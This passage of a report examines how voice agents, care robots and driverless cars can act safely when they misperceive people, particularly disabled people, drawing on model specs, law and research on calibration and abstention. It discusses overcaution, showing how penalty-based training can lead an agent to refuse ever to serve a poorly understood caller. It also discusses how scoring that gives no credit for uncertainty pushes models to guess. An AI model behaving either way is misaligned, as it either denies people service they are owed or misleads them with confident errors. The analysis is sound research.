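Depending on another person can be a good alternative if the caller has chosen that person. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers on technology that supports disabled people's social lives. Most such technology aims at independence, but disabled people's own accounts often show a preference for relying on one another. Mrs Hague may be happy for her daughter to ring on her behalf, but that is Mrs Hague's decision, and the surgery should not make it a condition of getting an appointment.

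Extra delay is the hardest part to avoid. If the agent books other callers' appointments in two minutes, even waiting until ten in the morning is a long delay. Holding both dates keeps her from losing the fifteenth to a caller the agent heard clearly. During opening hours, her place in the reception queue should count from when she first rang. The surgery can check for extra delay by comparing the time from first call to confirmed booking for callers whose requests the agent declined with the time for everyone else.

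She also shouldn't have to start again, so reception needs the same details it would get at a handover. The surgery should keep her call open in its records until she has her appointment. The South Yorkshire surgery counted a tearful caller's abandoned call as answered, so it had no reason to ring her back.

### What developers ask of their models

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. On that ranking, an agent that is probably wrong should give no answer. The ranking makes sense for a factual question that the user can look up elsewhere, but it puts "no answer" in the same place for everyone, and a person who depends on voice control has much more to lose from getting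 no answer.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. The 18 August 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The next version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

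The October version also warns against paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its statement that a model which makes up its own mind about a person's true wishes "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. For a voice agent, this supports telling Mrs Hague about the doubt and letting her decide, rather than filling in the date she "probably" meant.

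Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, whatever instructions a business has given, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It doesn't have to explain why. When someone's life is at risk, it should point them to emergency services or basic safety information. If it does only part of a task, it should not present the result as complete. The constitution also treats excessive caution as a real drawback. Claude should consider whether a risk falls only on people who have consented to it, and should generally favour a person's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only that person.

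A surgery could instruct a Claude-based agent to discuss only appointments, but the agent should still tell a caller who wants a prescription that it can't help with that. Callers are owed more than being told to look elsewhere. The surgery has to staff a telephone line and hold callers' places in the queue, because a model can't do either.

These documents set goals that models do not always meet. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the Spec as a "north star" for intended behaviour. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those tests cover the whole Spec and predate its October version, so they are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has misheard a caller. Even a model that follows either document perfectly cannot report uncertainty it doesn't have, as when the recogniser passes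 on "fifth" with high confidence.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to give the organisation that deploys it instructions describing its accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, these must include the system's performance for "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is meant to be used. The Act does not require anyone to read this information out to callers.

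The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating emergency calls and sorting emergency patients by urgency, but probably not an agent that only moves appointments. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. So nobody can have enforced Article 13 against a voice agent yet, and because it is EU law, it would not cover a surgery in Rotherham.

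In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 already requires organisations that serve the public to take reasonable steps to avoid putting disabled people at a substantial disadvantage through the way they work. They cannot charge the disabled person for these steps. The duty is anticipatory, so a surgery has to consider patients with speech disabilities before one of them rings. What is reasonable depends on factors such as cost and practicality, but a surgery that already has a receptionist would struggle to argue that letting these patients reach the receptionist directly is unreasonable. The surgery has this duty even if a supplier built and runs the agent.

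Mrs Hague would qualify as disabled if the effects of her stroke are substantial and have lasted, or are likely to last, at least a year. An accent is not a disability. A Polish caller might be able to argue indirect race discrimination, because the Act counts national origin as part of race, but a caller with a broad Yorkshire accent almost certainly could not. Some of the callers who complained about Emma may therefore have had as much trouble as Mrs Hague but have no claim under the Act.

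British courts have applied the duty to cases about communication. In 2021 the High Court ruled that the government had breached it by holding two Covid briefings without a sign language interpreter. No published judgment appears to have applied the duty to a voice agent that misheard someone.

In the United States, regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require public bodies and businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with people who have hearing, vision or speech disabilities. A public body or business can refuse a particular aid if it would fundamentally alter the service or be an undue burden, but must then look for another that works. The rules also require automated telephone systems to work in real time for people who use aids such as relay services. In one kind of relay, a trained operator repeats the words of a caller whose speech is hard to understand.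 An agent that cut off the operator or could not handle the pauses could put the business in breach of the rules.

Under the same regulations, a business may impose safety requirements only if they are based on actual risks, not on speculation, stereotypes or generalisations about disabled people. This test roughly separates justified refusal from ableist paternalism. A bank could defend declining a large transfer because its agent had failed to establish the account number on that call, but it would find it much harder to defend declining all transfers from people with slurred speech.

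The nearest American case is an employment complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed in March 2025 for a deaf Indigenous woman. She had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit and had to take an automated video interview supplied by HireVue. The groups argued that speech recognition tends to work worse for deaf speakers and for people whose speech differs from its training data, and that Intuit had refused her request for human captioning. Both companies rejected the allegations. The complaint named the developer as well as the employer, but it was filed under employment law, which differs from the rules for a business serving its customers.

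| Law | Who has the duty | Applied to a voice agent that misheard a customer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, usually the developer | No, it does not apply yet |
| UK Equality Act, reasonable adjustments | The organisation serving the public | No published judgment found |
| US rules on effective communication | The public body or business | No published ruling found |

In Britain and the United States, the duty falls mainly on the surgery or shop, which usually has no way to measure how often its agent mishears people with a particular disability. The developer could measure this but often has no legal duty to tell anyone. Until that changes, a surgery can ask for those error rates before signing a contract, and require in it that the agent pass callers to reception the first time they ask.

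## What should a robot or vehicle do when it misreads the people around it?

The surgery's voice agent could keep Mrs Hague's Tuesday appointment while it checked the date, but a robot often can't leave things as they are while it checks. Suppose a care robot is lifting her from bed to a chair. Her stroke has weakened one arm, so she holds on with only the other. The robot learned from people who hold on with both hands, so it treats her loose arm as a sign that she wants to stop, but halting would leave her hanging in mid-air.

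A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second, so it has no time to ask someone at the kerb what they are about to do. Pedestrians also haven't agreed to deal with the car and can't opt out, unlike Mrs Hague, who rang the surgery and can ask for a receptionist. A camera system can also miss a person completely, which happens more often with some postures than others. When it does, there is no detection to flag as uncertain.

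Robots have one advantage over booking systems because they can adjust their movement gradually. When a robot's perception is uncertain, it can slow down, leave a wider gap or look again from another angle, often without giving up the task.

### Acting only when one option is left

Much of the research on when a robot should ask for help builds on KnowNo, a method Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and a program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. The program removes every option that scores below a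 cutoff. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

The cutoff comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that returns a set of candidate answers containing the right one at a chosen rate. The developer collects *N* example situations and marks the right answer in each. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the model's score for option *y* in situation *x*, each example gets the number

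κᵢ = 1 − *f*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

which is large when the model gave the right answer a low score. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate ε and sorts these numbers from smallest to largest. The one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, is *q̂*. In a new situation, the robot keeps the options

*C*(*x*) = { *y* : *f*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 1 − *q̂* }

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st number is 0.7, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.3. It would ask about the bowls if the plastic one scored 0.55 and the metal one 0.35. It would act without asking if they scored 0.8 and 0.1.

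The basic guarantee is that the right answer *y* is in the set with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

P(*y* ∈ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its κ is equally likely to land in any of 401 places in the order. The chance that it lands at or below the 341st number is at least 341/401, just over 85%. This chance is an average over all the sets of 400 examples the developer might have collected. Ren and colleagues make the cutoff slightly more cautious, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the examples they actually have. As long as people answer the robot's questions correctly, it can choose a wrong plan only when the right one is missing from its set of options, so the 85% figure also applies to its choice of plan.

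The guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be calibrated, or even good. A poor model gives right answers low scores, which lowers the cutoff, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. It still met the target, but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

When a task has several steps, each action changes what the robot faces next, so the steps are not independent examples. KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one example and gives it the lowest score among its correct steps, so the same cutoff works at every step.

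The researchers tested KnowNo on real robot arms that sorted toy food or handled objects in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler rule that keeps adding options until their total probability passes a limit. They tuned this limit so that the rule's plans were as accurate as KnowNo's.

| | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, target 75%: KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
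| Toy food: simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Toy food: never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85%: KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen: simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen: never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo needed less help to reach the same accuracy, but it still asked a question in nine out of ten toy-food trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because the guarantee covers only the choice of action, not whether the robot carries it out successfully.

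The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly, so it doesn't cover errors in perceiving a person. If a speech recogniser transcribes "the plastic bowl" as "the metal bowl", the planner receives a clear instruction, keeps one option and acts. A developer could extend the guarantee to such errors by calibrating on real recordings, with what each speaker meant as the right answer.

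Later versions extend the method. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that checks a robot's possible actions. Its calibration penalises leaving out any suitable option, so that the robot asks about all the plausible ones instead of guessing what the person has left unstated. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) lets an unsure robot ask other robots for help, as well as people. Asking other robots is unlikely to help if they all misperceive the person in the same way.

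### Nine users at 90% and one at 40%

Suppose ten residents of a care home use a robot equally often. It does the right thing 90% of the time for nine of them and 40% of the time for the tenth. Overall it succeeds (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 85% of the time, which meets a guarantee of 85%. The guarantee limits only how often the robot fails overall, so it allows the robot to fail one resident far more often than the others. Collecting more examples from the same ten people would not change that.

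If the robot moves to a home where half the residents are like the tenth, its success rate falls to 65%. The guarantee no longer applies there, because the new situations don't come from the same source as the examples.

A robot that serves only one person can avoid this problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration examples from its user at home. If all the examples come from Mrs Hague, the average covers only her requests. Marking 400 examples took the researchers about an hour and a half, but making 400 requests would take her far longer. The formula still works with 40 examples, but the robot's true success rate for her could easily be 5 points away from 85%, compared with about 2 points with 400 examples. For a robot that serves many people, developers can try to guarantee a success rate for each group, which needs much more data.

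*CoCoNav* (2026), a system for robots that move through crowds, adjusts its calibration while it runs because the standard method cannot follow errors that change over time. A robot that predicts where people will walk can check each prediction against where they went a moment later, whereas a voice agent that mishears a date gets no such correction. *CoCoNav* limits only the average error over a long run, so a robot could misjudge the one wheelchair user it meets in an hour and still stay within the limit. The robot also cannot learn from a person it never detected.

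### Failure alarms for newer robots

KnowNo relies on a language model that chooses from a list. Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Several of the leading models produce continuous movements and give no probabilities, so researchers have had to look for other signs of uncertainty.

One way to detect a likely failure is to alter the model slightly and see whether its planned movements change. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add small random changes to some of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They then compare the movements planned by the original and four altered copies, which should be similar in situations that training covered well. This comparison may reveal a mistake that the original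 model makes every time, which sampling that model repeatedly can miss.

Lee and Har tested this alarm on 6,000 simulated attempts in which objects had moved or changed appearance, or the background was different. Its AUROC averaged 0.866, compared with 0.814 for repeated sampling. In one failed attempt, the arm picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had been in training. The alarm went off before the task failed. But on average, alarms came more than halfway through an attempt, which may be too late if the robot is already holding someone.

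The alarm also uses conformal prediction, but to limit false alarms. Lee and Har set the threshold from successful attempts in familiar conditions, so at most 5% of such attempts should trigger the alarm. They give no guarantee about how many failures it misses. Even a 5% false alarm rate matters when a robot handles people, because a robot that lifts Mrs Hague six times a day could halt needlessly about twice a week.

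*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an attempt at a task will succeed. It attaches random labels of +1 or −1 to moments from successful demonstrations and trains a small network to reproduce them. When many moments are similar, their labels tend to cancel out and the network's output is close to zero, but for a rare moment the output stays large. The size of the output therefore measures how unusual the present moment is for that stage of the task, and a second step uses attempts that succeeded or failed to convert this into a probability.

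In simulation, having an expert policy briefly take over in the 10% of attempts with the worst scores raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%. Random takeovers in 9% of attempts raised it only to 89.7%. The researchers chose which attempts to help after seeing the complete record of each one, which a robot could not do while operating. More help was not always better, as the success rate was 92.0% when the expert stepped in 30% of the time.

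The confidence scores were less useful on a real robot arm. Huang and colleagues evaluated them with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The arm folded a towel successfully in 24 of 48 attempts, and the Brier score for that task was 0.271, worse than the 0.25 that always answering "50%" would have scored. On the other two tasks, always giving the task's overall success rate would also have done at least as well as the confidence scores, although nobody knew those rates beforehand.

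In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) update the estimated chance of success during the task. They train each estimate to match the next one, and the last to match the outcome. On a real robot arm doing tasks that were new to the predictor, this raised one predictor's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.68, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. The robot stops when the estimate drops too low, which assumes that stopping prevents damage.

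Another system, from *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026), asks for help instead. A small network estimates how far the robot's next movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold. The developer sets a limit on failures, and the system looks for the threshold that meets it with the fewest requests, though the number of requests has no upper limit.

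To choose the threshold, the developer runs a set of complete tasks with each candidate and counts the failures, *F*. The developer then uses the binomial distribution to calculate the chance of seeing *F* or fewer failures if the true failure rate were exactly the limit ε. A candidate passes only if this chance is no greater than the permitted chance of error divided by *K*, the number of candidates. Dividing by *K* limits the risk that a bad candidate passes by luck because many were tested.

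The system reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 simulated settings, though some targets were modest and the expert helped a lot. On long tasks, one model had a target of 40% and succeeded 42.7% of the time, with the expert making two thirds of the decisions. The timing of requests did matter, as this model succeeded 72.0% of the time across four sets of tasks, on average, compared with 65.5% when it asked equally often at random moments. The expert was another trained policy that answered instantly and never got tired, whereas Mrs Hague's carer could not answer at half of a robot's decision points.

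This calibration would also be unacceptable for a robot that lifts people, because the method relies on counting failures, and dropping a person could injure them in a way that dropping a simulated bowl does not. A developer would need to use weighted dummies for the first tests, and could later count each time a carer had to step in as a failure.

These four studies changed objects, positions, backgrounds, lighting and cameras but did not test variation among people, so they cannot show whether an alarm would work when a robot misreads a tremor or a weak arm. Roboticists can recruit for such differences. *AnyUser* (2026) tested a system that takes instructions as sketches on a photograph, and its 32 participants included older adults and people with communication impairments. But it measured whether they could instruct the robot, not whether the robot perceived some of them worse.

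### Predicting what a person will do

Other research does concern people, but mostly how to avoid hitting them or predict what they plan to do. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses conformal prediction to draw a region that the robot must stay out of around each of a person's joints. The median region was 7.6 times smaller than one based on the safety standard ISO 13855, which assumes people can move at up to 2 metres per second. Smaller regions let a robot work closer to people without stopping.

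The cruder model may be fairer, however. It assumes a maximum speed, so once the camera has located someone, it covers any movement slower than that, whether even or lurching. The smaller regions depend on the recordings used to calibrate and test them, which came from Human3.6M, a standard collection of movements by 11 professional actors. Those recordings are little guide to how someone with a walking frame moves.

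In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) studied devices that predict a user's next everyday action and assist with it. Calibration reduced the mismatch between the predictions' confidence and their accuracy about tenfold. The device then helps when confidence is high and otherwise holds back. That is sensible before an action starts, but if the user is already halfway out of a chair and leaning on the device, holding back could make them fall.

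A robot can also start with help that would be useful whatever the person intends. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that brings parts to a worker assembling one of two wooden insect hotels. The robot usually began by fetching parts that both designs need, and kept watching the worker before it brought a part that only one design uses. It completed all 20 runs of one simulated scenario, but the runs lasted 344 seconds on average, and the worker spent 227 of those waiting for parts.

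### Stopping safely

Engineers of driverless cars use two established ideas to deal with situations a system cannot handle. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions they designed the system for, such as particular streets, speeds, weather and times of day. The *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue. Both terms come from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an engineering association.

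The best way to stop depends on where the vehicle is. On a quiet street it can pull over, but if it stops in a fast lane the car behind may hit it. Choosing how to stop also requires perception. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and lost track of her under the car. To reduce risk, the taxi pulled over out of traffic, dragging her about six metres and injuring her further. After any collision that might involve a person, a vehicle should therefore stay where it is until a human has checked.

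For a robot that lifts people, the safe state changes from one moment to the next.

| When the doubt arises | Safest response |
|---|---|
| Before the robot touches Mrs Hague | Wait and ask her |
| When she is partly raised and still over the bed | Lower her slowly |
| When she is between the bed and the chair | Continue slowly to the nearer one and call a carer |

The robot should do most of its checking before it lifts her, when a delay would do little harm. Its designers also need to test each of these responses with people of different builds and abilities, because a slow descent may be comfortable for one person but painful for another.

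Handing control to the user is not always safe either. *Assistron* (2026) describes a robot arm that makes the large reaching movements itself and asks the user to step in when it touches an object, which is where the models controlling such arms tend to fail. This approach raised success rates and took users less effort than steering the arm throughout. But the user has to help at the most delicate moment, which may be the hardest part for someone who needs the arm because their hands shake.

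### Could a domain be defined by the people present?

Operators already keep driverless cars out of heavy snow if the sensors do not work well in it. If a car detects wheelchair users poorly, an operator could in theory similarly have the car stop or stay away whenever one is near.

This would not work well on a public road. A car can measure snowfall, but it detects wheelchair users poorly, so it may not notice when one enters the street. Avoiding places such as hospitals and care homes would not solve this, since wheelchair users go elsewhere too. It would also deprive the people who live there of a taxi service many may need.

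A car should assume that anyone may be present and set its speed for the people it detects worst. Suppose it detects most pedestrians from 40 metres away, but a wheelchair user beside parked cars from only 15. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 23 metres from 50 km/h. On streets with parked cars, it should therefore drive no faster than about 39 km/h, the speed from which it can stop within 15 metres. This rule does not require the car to identify anyone, and it makes passengers' journeys slightly longer. The operator needs to measure the detection distance for wheelchair users, and a lower speed will not help if the car fails to detect them at all.

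The case is different for a robot that handles a known group of people. Carers assess each person before using a hoist, and a care home could do the same before a robot lifts a resident. The robot's domain would then include the residents staff had tested it with. Staff can check who is in the bed, so the rule does not depend on the robot's perception. Carers should still lift the other residents, without making them wait longer. The home should also retest the robot with a resident whose condition changes, such as after a second stroke.

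### Showing doubt to users and passers-by

A robot's movement can show what it is about to do. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes robot arms that help people with motor impairments by combining the user's joystick commands with the robot's own movements. If the robot has correctly inferred that the user wants a tissue but doesn't show it, the user keeps steering unnecessarily. The system therefore moves the arm to make the inferred goal obvious. If the inference is wrong, the user can see this early and correct it without speaking.

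Numbers give people only limited help in predicting whether a robot will succeed. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) examined which kinds of information improve these predictions. An estimated success rate was the most useful, but people who had one were still right only 61.9% of the time.

Bystanders see a robot briefly and have no reason to study it. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), Yu, Wang and colleagues put what looked like a delivery robot on a Sydney university campus for 15.5 hours. It drove up to a puddle full of leaves and stopped, as though it could not tell whether the way was clear. Then a pair of binocular-like lenses flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw the puddle highlighted on a screen, with a request for help, and could answer aloud. Researchers secretly controlled the robot and its replies.

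People stepped in 29 times, alone or in groups. Based on the researchers' counts of foot traffic, roughly 13,000 people walked past. Most helpers told the robot it could go ahead, a few cleared the leaves, and two pushed it. The team added a waving flag and later a beep, but neither attracted many more helpers. Of 21 people who noticed the robot and left, nine had not realised it needed help. Some took the flag for a greeting or the beep for a warning to keep clear. Another nine understood that the robot was in difficulty but did not help, mostly because it belonged to someone else or they felt unqualified.

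Those who did help generally liked the robot more for being unsure. Yu and colleagues interviewed 24 of the individuals and groups who had engaged with it. Ten participants said they trusted it more, six said their trust had not changed much, and one trusted it less. Several wrongly believed that their answers were helping it learn, and this belief accounted for part of the trust. Most passers-by were students, and nobody depended on the robot. The researchers also warn that companies could come to rely on free labour from the public, and that bystanders may give bad advice.

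In this study the robot was unsure about a puddle, so the results may not apply when a robot is unsure about a person. Highlighting Mrs Hague on a screen and asking strangers what she is would humiliate her. Lenses at knee height also exclude people who can't bend down, and a speech recogniser has to process any spoken answer.

If a delivery robot cannot tell which way a pedestrian is going to walk, it should stop early, leave them most of the pavement and make it obvious that it is waiting. It does not need to explain why. If it still needs help, it should contact a remote operator.

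## How can this restraint be trained?

A developer can train the recogniser on more speech like Mrs Hague's, so that the agent mishears her less often, and can train the agent to hold back when it has probably misheard her. Improving recognition is the better remedy, because a caller whom the agent understands doesn't have to wait or repeat anything. But the agent will still understand some people badly, and training it to be cautious can make it refuse to help them at all.

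### More recordings of disabled people's speech

The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois collects recordings from people whose conditions affect their speech and shares them with researchers and companies. In 2025 it ran a competition to find out how much these recordings could improve speech recognition. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data contained about 415 hours of speech from 524 people who have Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, or who have had a stroke. The final test used speakers and sentences that did not appear in the training data.

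The baseline, an unmodified large version of Whisper, had a word error rate of 17.8%. Twelve of the 22 teams beat it, and the winners, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, reached 8.1%. In *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose an already very accurate recogniser and trained it further on the project's recordings. Waiting for a general upgrade would have been less reliable, since a newer version of Whisper did worse than the baseline, at 22.8%.

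The winning system still served some people badly. Its average error rate for speakers with Parkinson's disease was 9.6%, but the standard deviation between speakers was 14 percentage points, so a few had much higher rates. People with Parkinson's disease supplied nearly three quarters of the training speech, and the test included too few people with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke for Zheng and colleagues to report their results separately. The 8.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work for Mrs Hague.

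The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) then organised a second competition, which became part of NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In its rules, the project promises a better balance between conditions and adds a contest for live transcription. The main measure is now the character error rate, so the results cannot be compared with the 8.1%. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, report that their entry scored 7.8% on the first hidden test, against 15.3% for the official baseline. Their live versions were almost as accurate and ran on ordinary processors, with typical delays totalling about 0.9 seconds, so a telephone agent could use something similar.

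They also grouped 124 speakers from outside the training data by how badly an unmodified Whisper transcribed them. The table gives character error rates on new sentences for Parakeet, the recogniser they started from, before and after further training.

| Whisper's errors with these speakers | Speakers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
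| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Training helped the worst-served speakers most, narrowing the gap between the top and bottom rows from about 50 points to 29. But an agent that gets 31% of characters wrong will still mishear many dates, and no one has tested whether people could use such a system. The Czech teenager who worked with Nadrchal and colleagues found a personal recogniser helpful despite its many errors. But a listener can often make sense of a garbled sentence, while a booking system needs the exact date.

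The evidence for stroke is limited. On a smaller panel, the error rate fell from 20.6% to 8.6%, but only four people on the panel had had a stroke, and the 95% interval for the 8.6% figure is 3% to 17%.

The system's accuracy depended more on whether the sentence was in its training data than on whether the speaker was. For new speakers, the error rate was 2.6% on sentences that other people had said in the training data and 6.4% on new sentences. The familiar sentences were shorter, which explains part of the difference. Even so, a supplier of appointment systems could reasonably start by recording many people with speech disabilities saying dates, names of medicines, "yes" and "no".

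### A score for "I don't know"

Training can also change what a model does when it is unsure. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whether the model learns to hold back therefore depends on how the program scores holding back.

The OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary scoring doesn't reward restraint. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such tests, a model that never guesses when unsure will rank below an otherwise identical model that always does.

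They propose taking points off for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*k*, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an average score of

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. In the surgery example, a wrong booking did five times as much harm as a handover, so the threshold was 80%, which corresponds to a penalty of 4. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each test question, so that the same model could answer more or less readily as the task requires.

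*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. On four sets of factual questions, with search results supplied, one model's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. When training instead scored "I don't know" as badly as a wrong answer, the same model almost never abstained, and got 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong. Scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer therefore reduced wrong answers by 29 percentage points and right answers by 8.

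Other ways of teaching caution lost more right answers. One method takes the questions a model never answers correctly, relabels them "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate those labels. When a second model answered without search results, this method cut its wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. Wei and colleagues' reward left almost as few wrong answers (12.9%) and nearly twice as many right ones (18.6%).

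*TIAR* (2026) points out that a penalty of 1 for wrong answers sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question. It instead increases the reward for abstaining on a question as more of the model's attempts at it fail. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains separate versions of a model with different penalties, so a surgery could use a more cautious version for prescriptions than for choosing leaflets.

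### A caller understood 60% of the time

Suppose the penalty is 3 and the agent understands a caller's requests 60% of the time. Acting scores 0.6 − (3 × 0.4) = −0.6 on average, and declining scores 0. Unless the agent can tell which of his requests it has heard correctly, it gets the best score by never serving him. A report on wrong bookings would not reveal this problem, because the agent would make no bookings for him.

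The reward produces this result because it treats a refusal as harmless. Raising the penalty to protect callers from wrong bookings makes the problem worse, because a penalty of 9 would also exclude callers the agent understands 85% of the time.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence accurately and decide later how the agent should act on it. At the same 70% confidence, the agent can then ask Mr Nowak a question but get a receptionist for Mrs Hague. A model trained only to answer or abstain cannot vary its response in this way.

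Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score for this. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is

*z* − (*q* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25, so a model that is likely to be wrong loses less by admitting it.

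If an answer's true chance of being right is *p* and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, which gives a reward of *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward needs both parts. With the Brier term alone, a model could give an absurd answer with zero confidence and lose nothing.

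Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They then tested it on the same kind of question and on six unfamiliar sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| | Reward for right answers only | With the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions: right answers | 63.0% | 62.1% |
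| Familiar questions: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar questions: right answers | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar questions: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The reward mattered much more than instructions. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. Prompts that tell a model to abstain have also had weak results.

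The trained model learned how often it was wrong much better than it learned which answers were wrong. Its calibration error was only 0.03, but a model that gave 62% confidence every time would also be well calibrated, and that confidence would be useless for finding mistakes. The trained model's average squared error was 0.21, a modest improvement on the roughly 0.235 that constant confidence would produce, and its AUROC was 0.69.

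*RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of reward by also using the confidence that a model expresses in its reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. If it always says 90% or 95%, it is never rewarded for saying 50%. Briefly training the model to imitate good examples first might widen the range. When Damani and colleagues tried this on mathematics, for another reason, calibration error on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those questions also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%.

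All of these models answered written questions. A developer could train a speech model with the same reward, setting *z* to 1 when the model gets the date right, but would need recordings with known answers from people whose speech the model recognizes poorly.

### Confidence in robots and transcripts

A robot can learn from whether its attempts succeed. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) uses OpenVLA, a model that gives a probability to each movement it chooses. Before training, those probabilities predicted failure slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.45.

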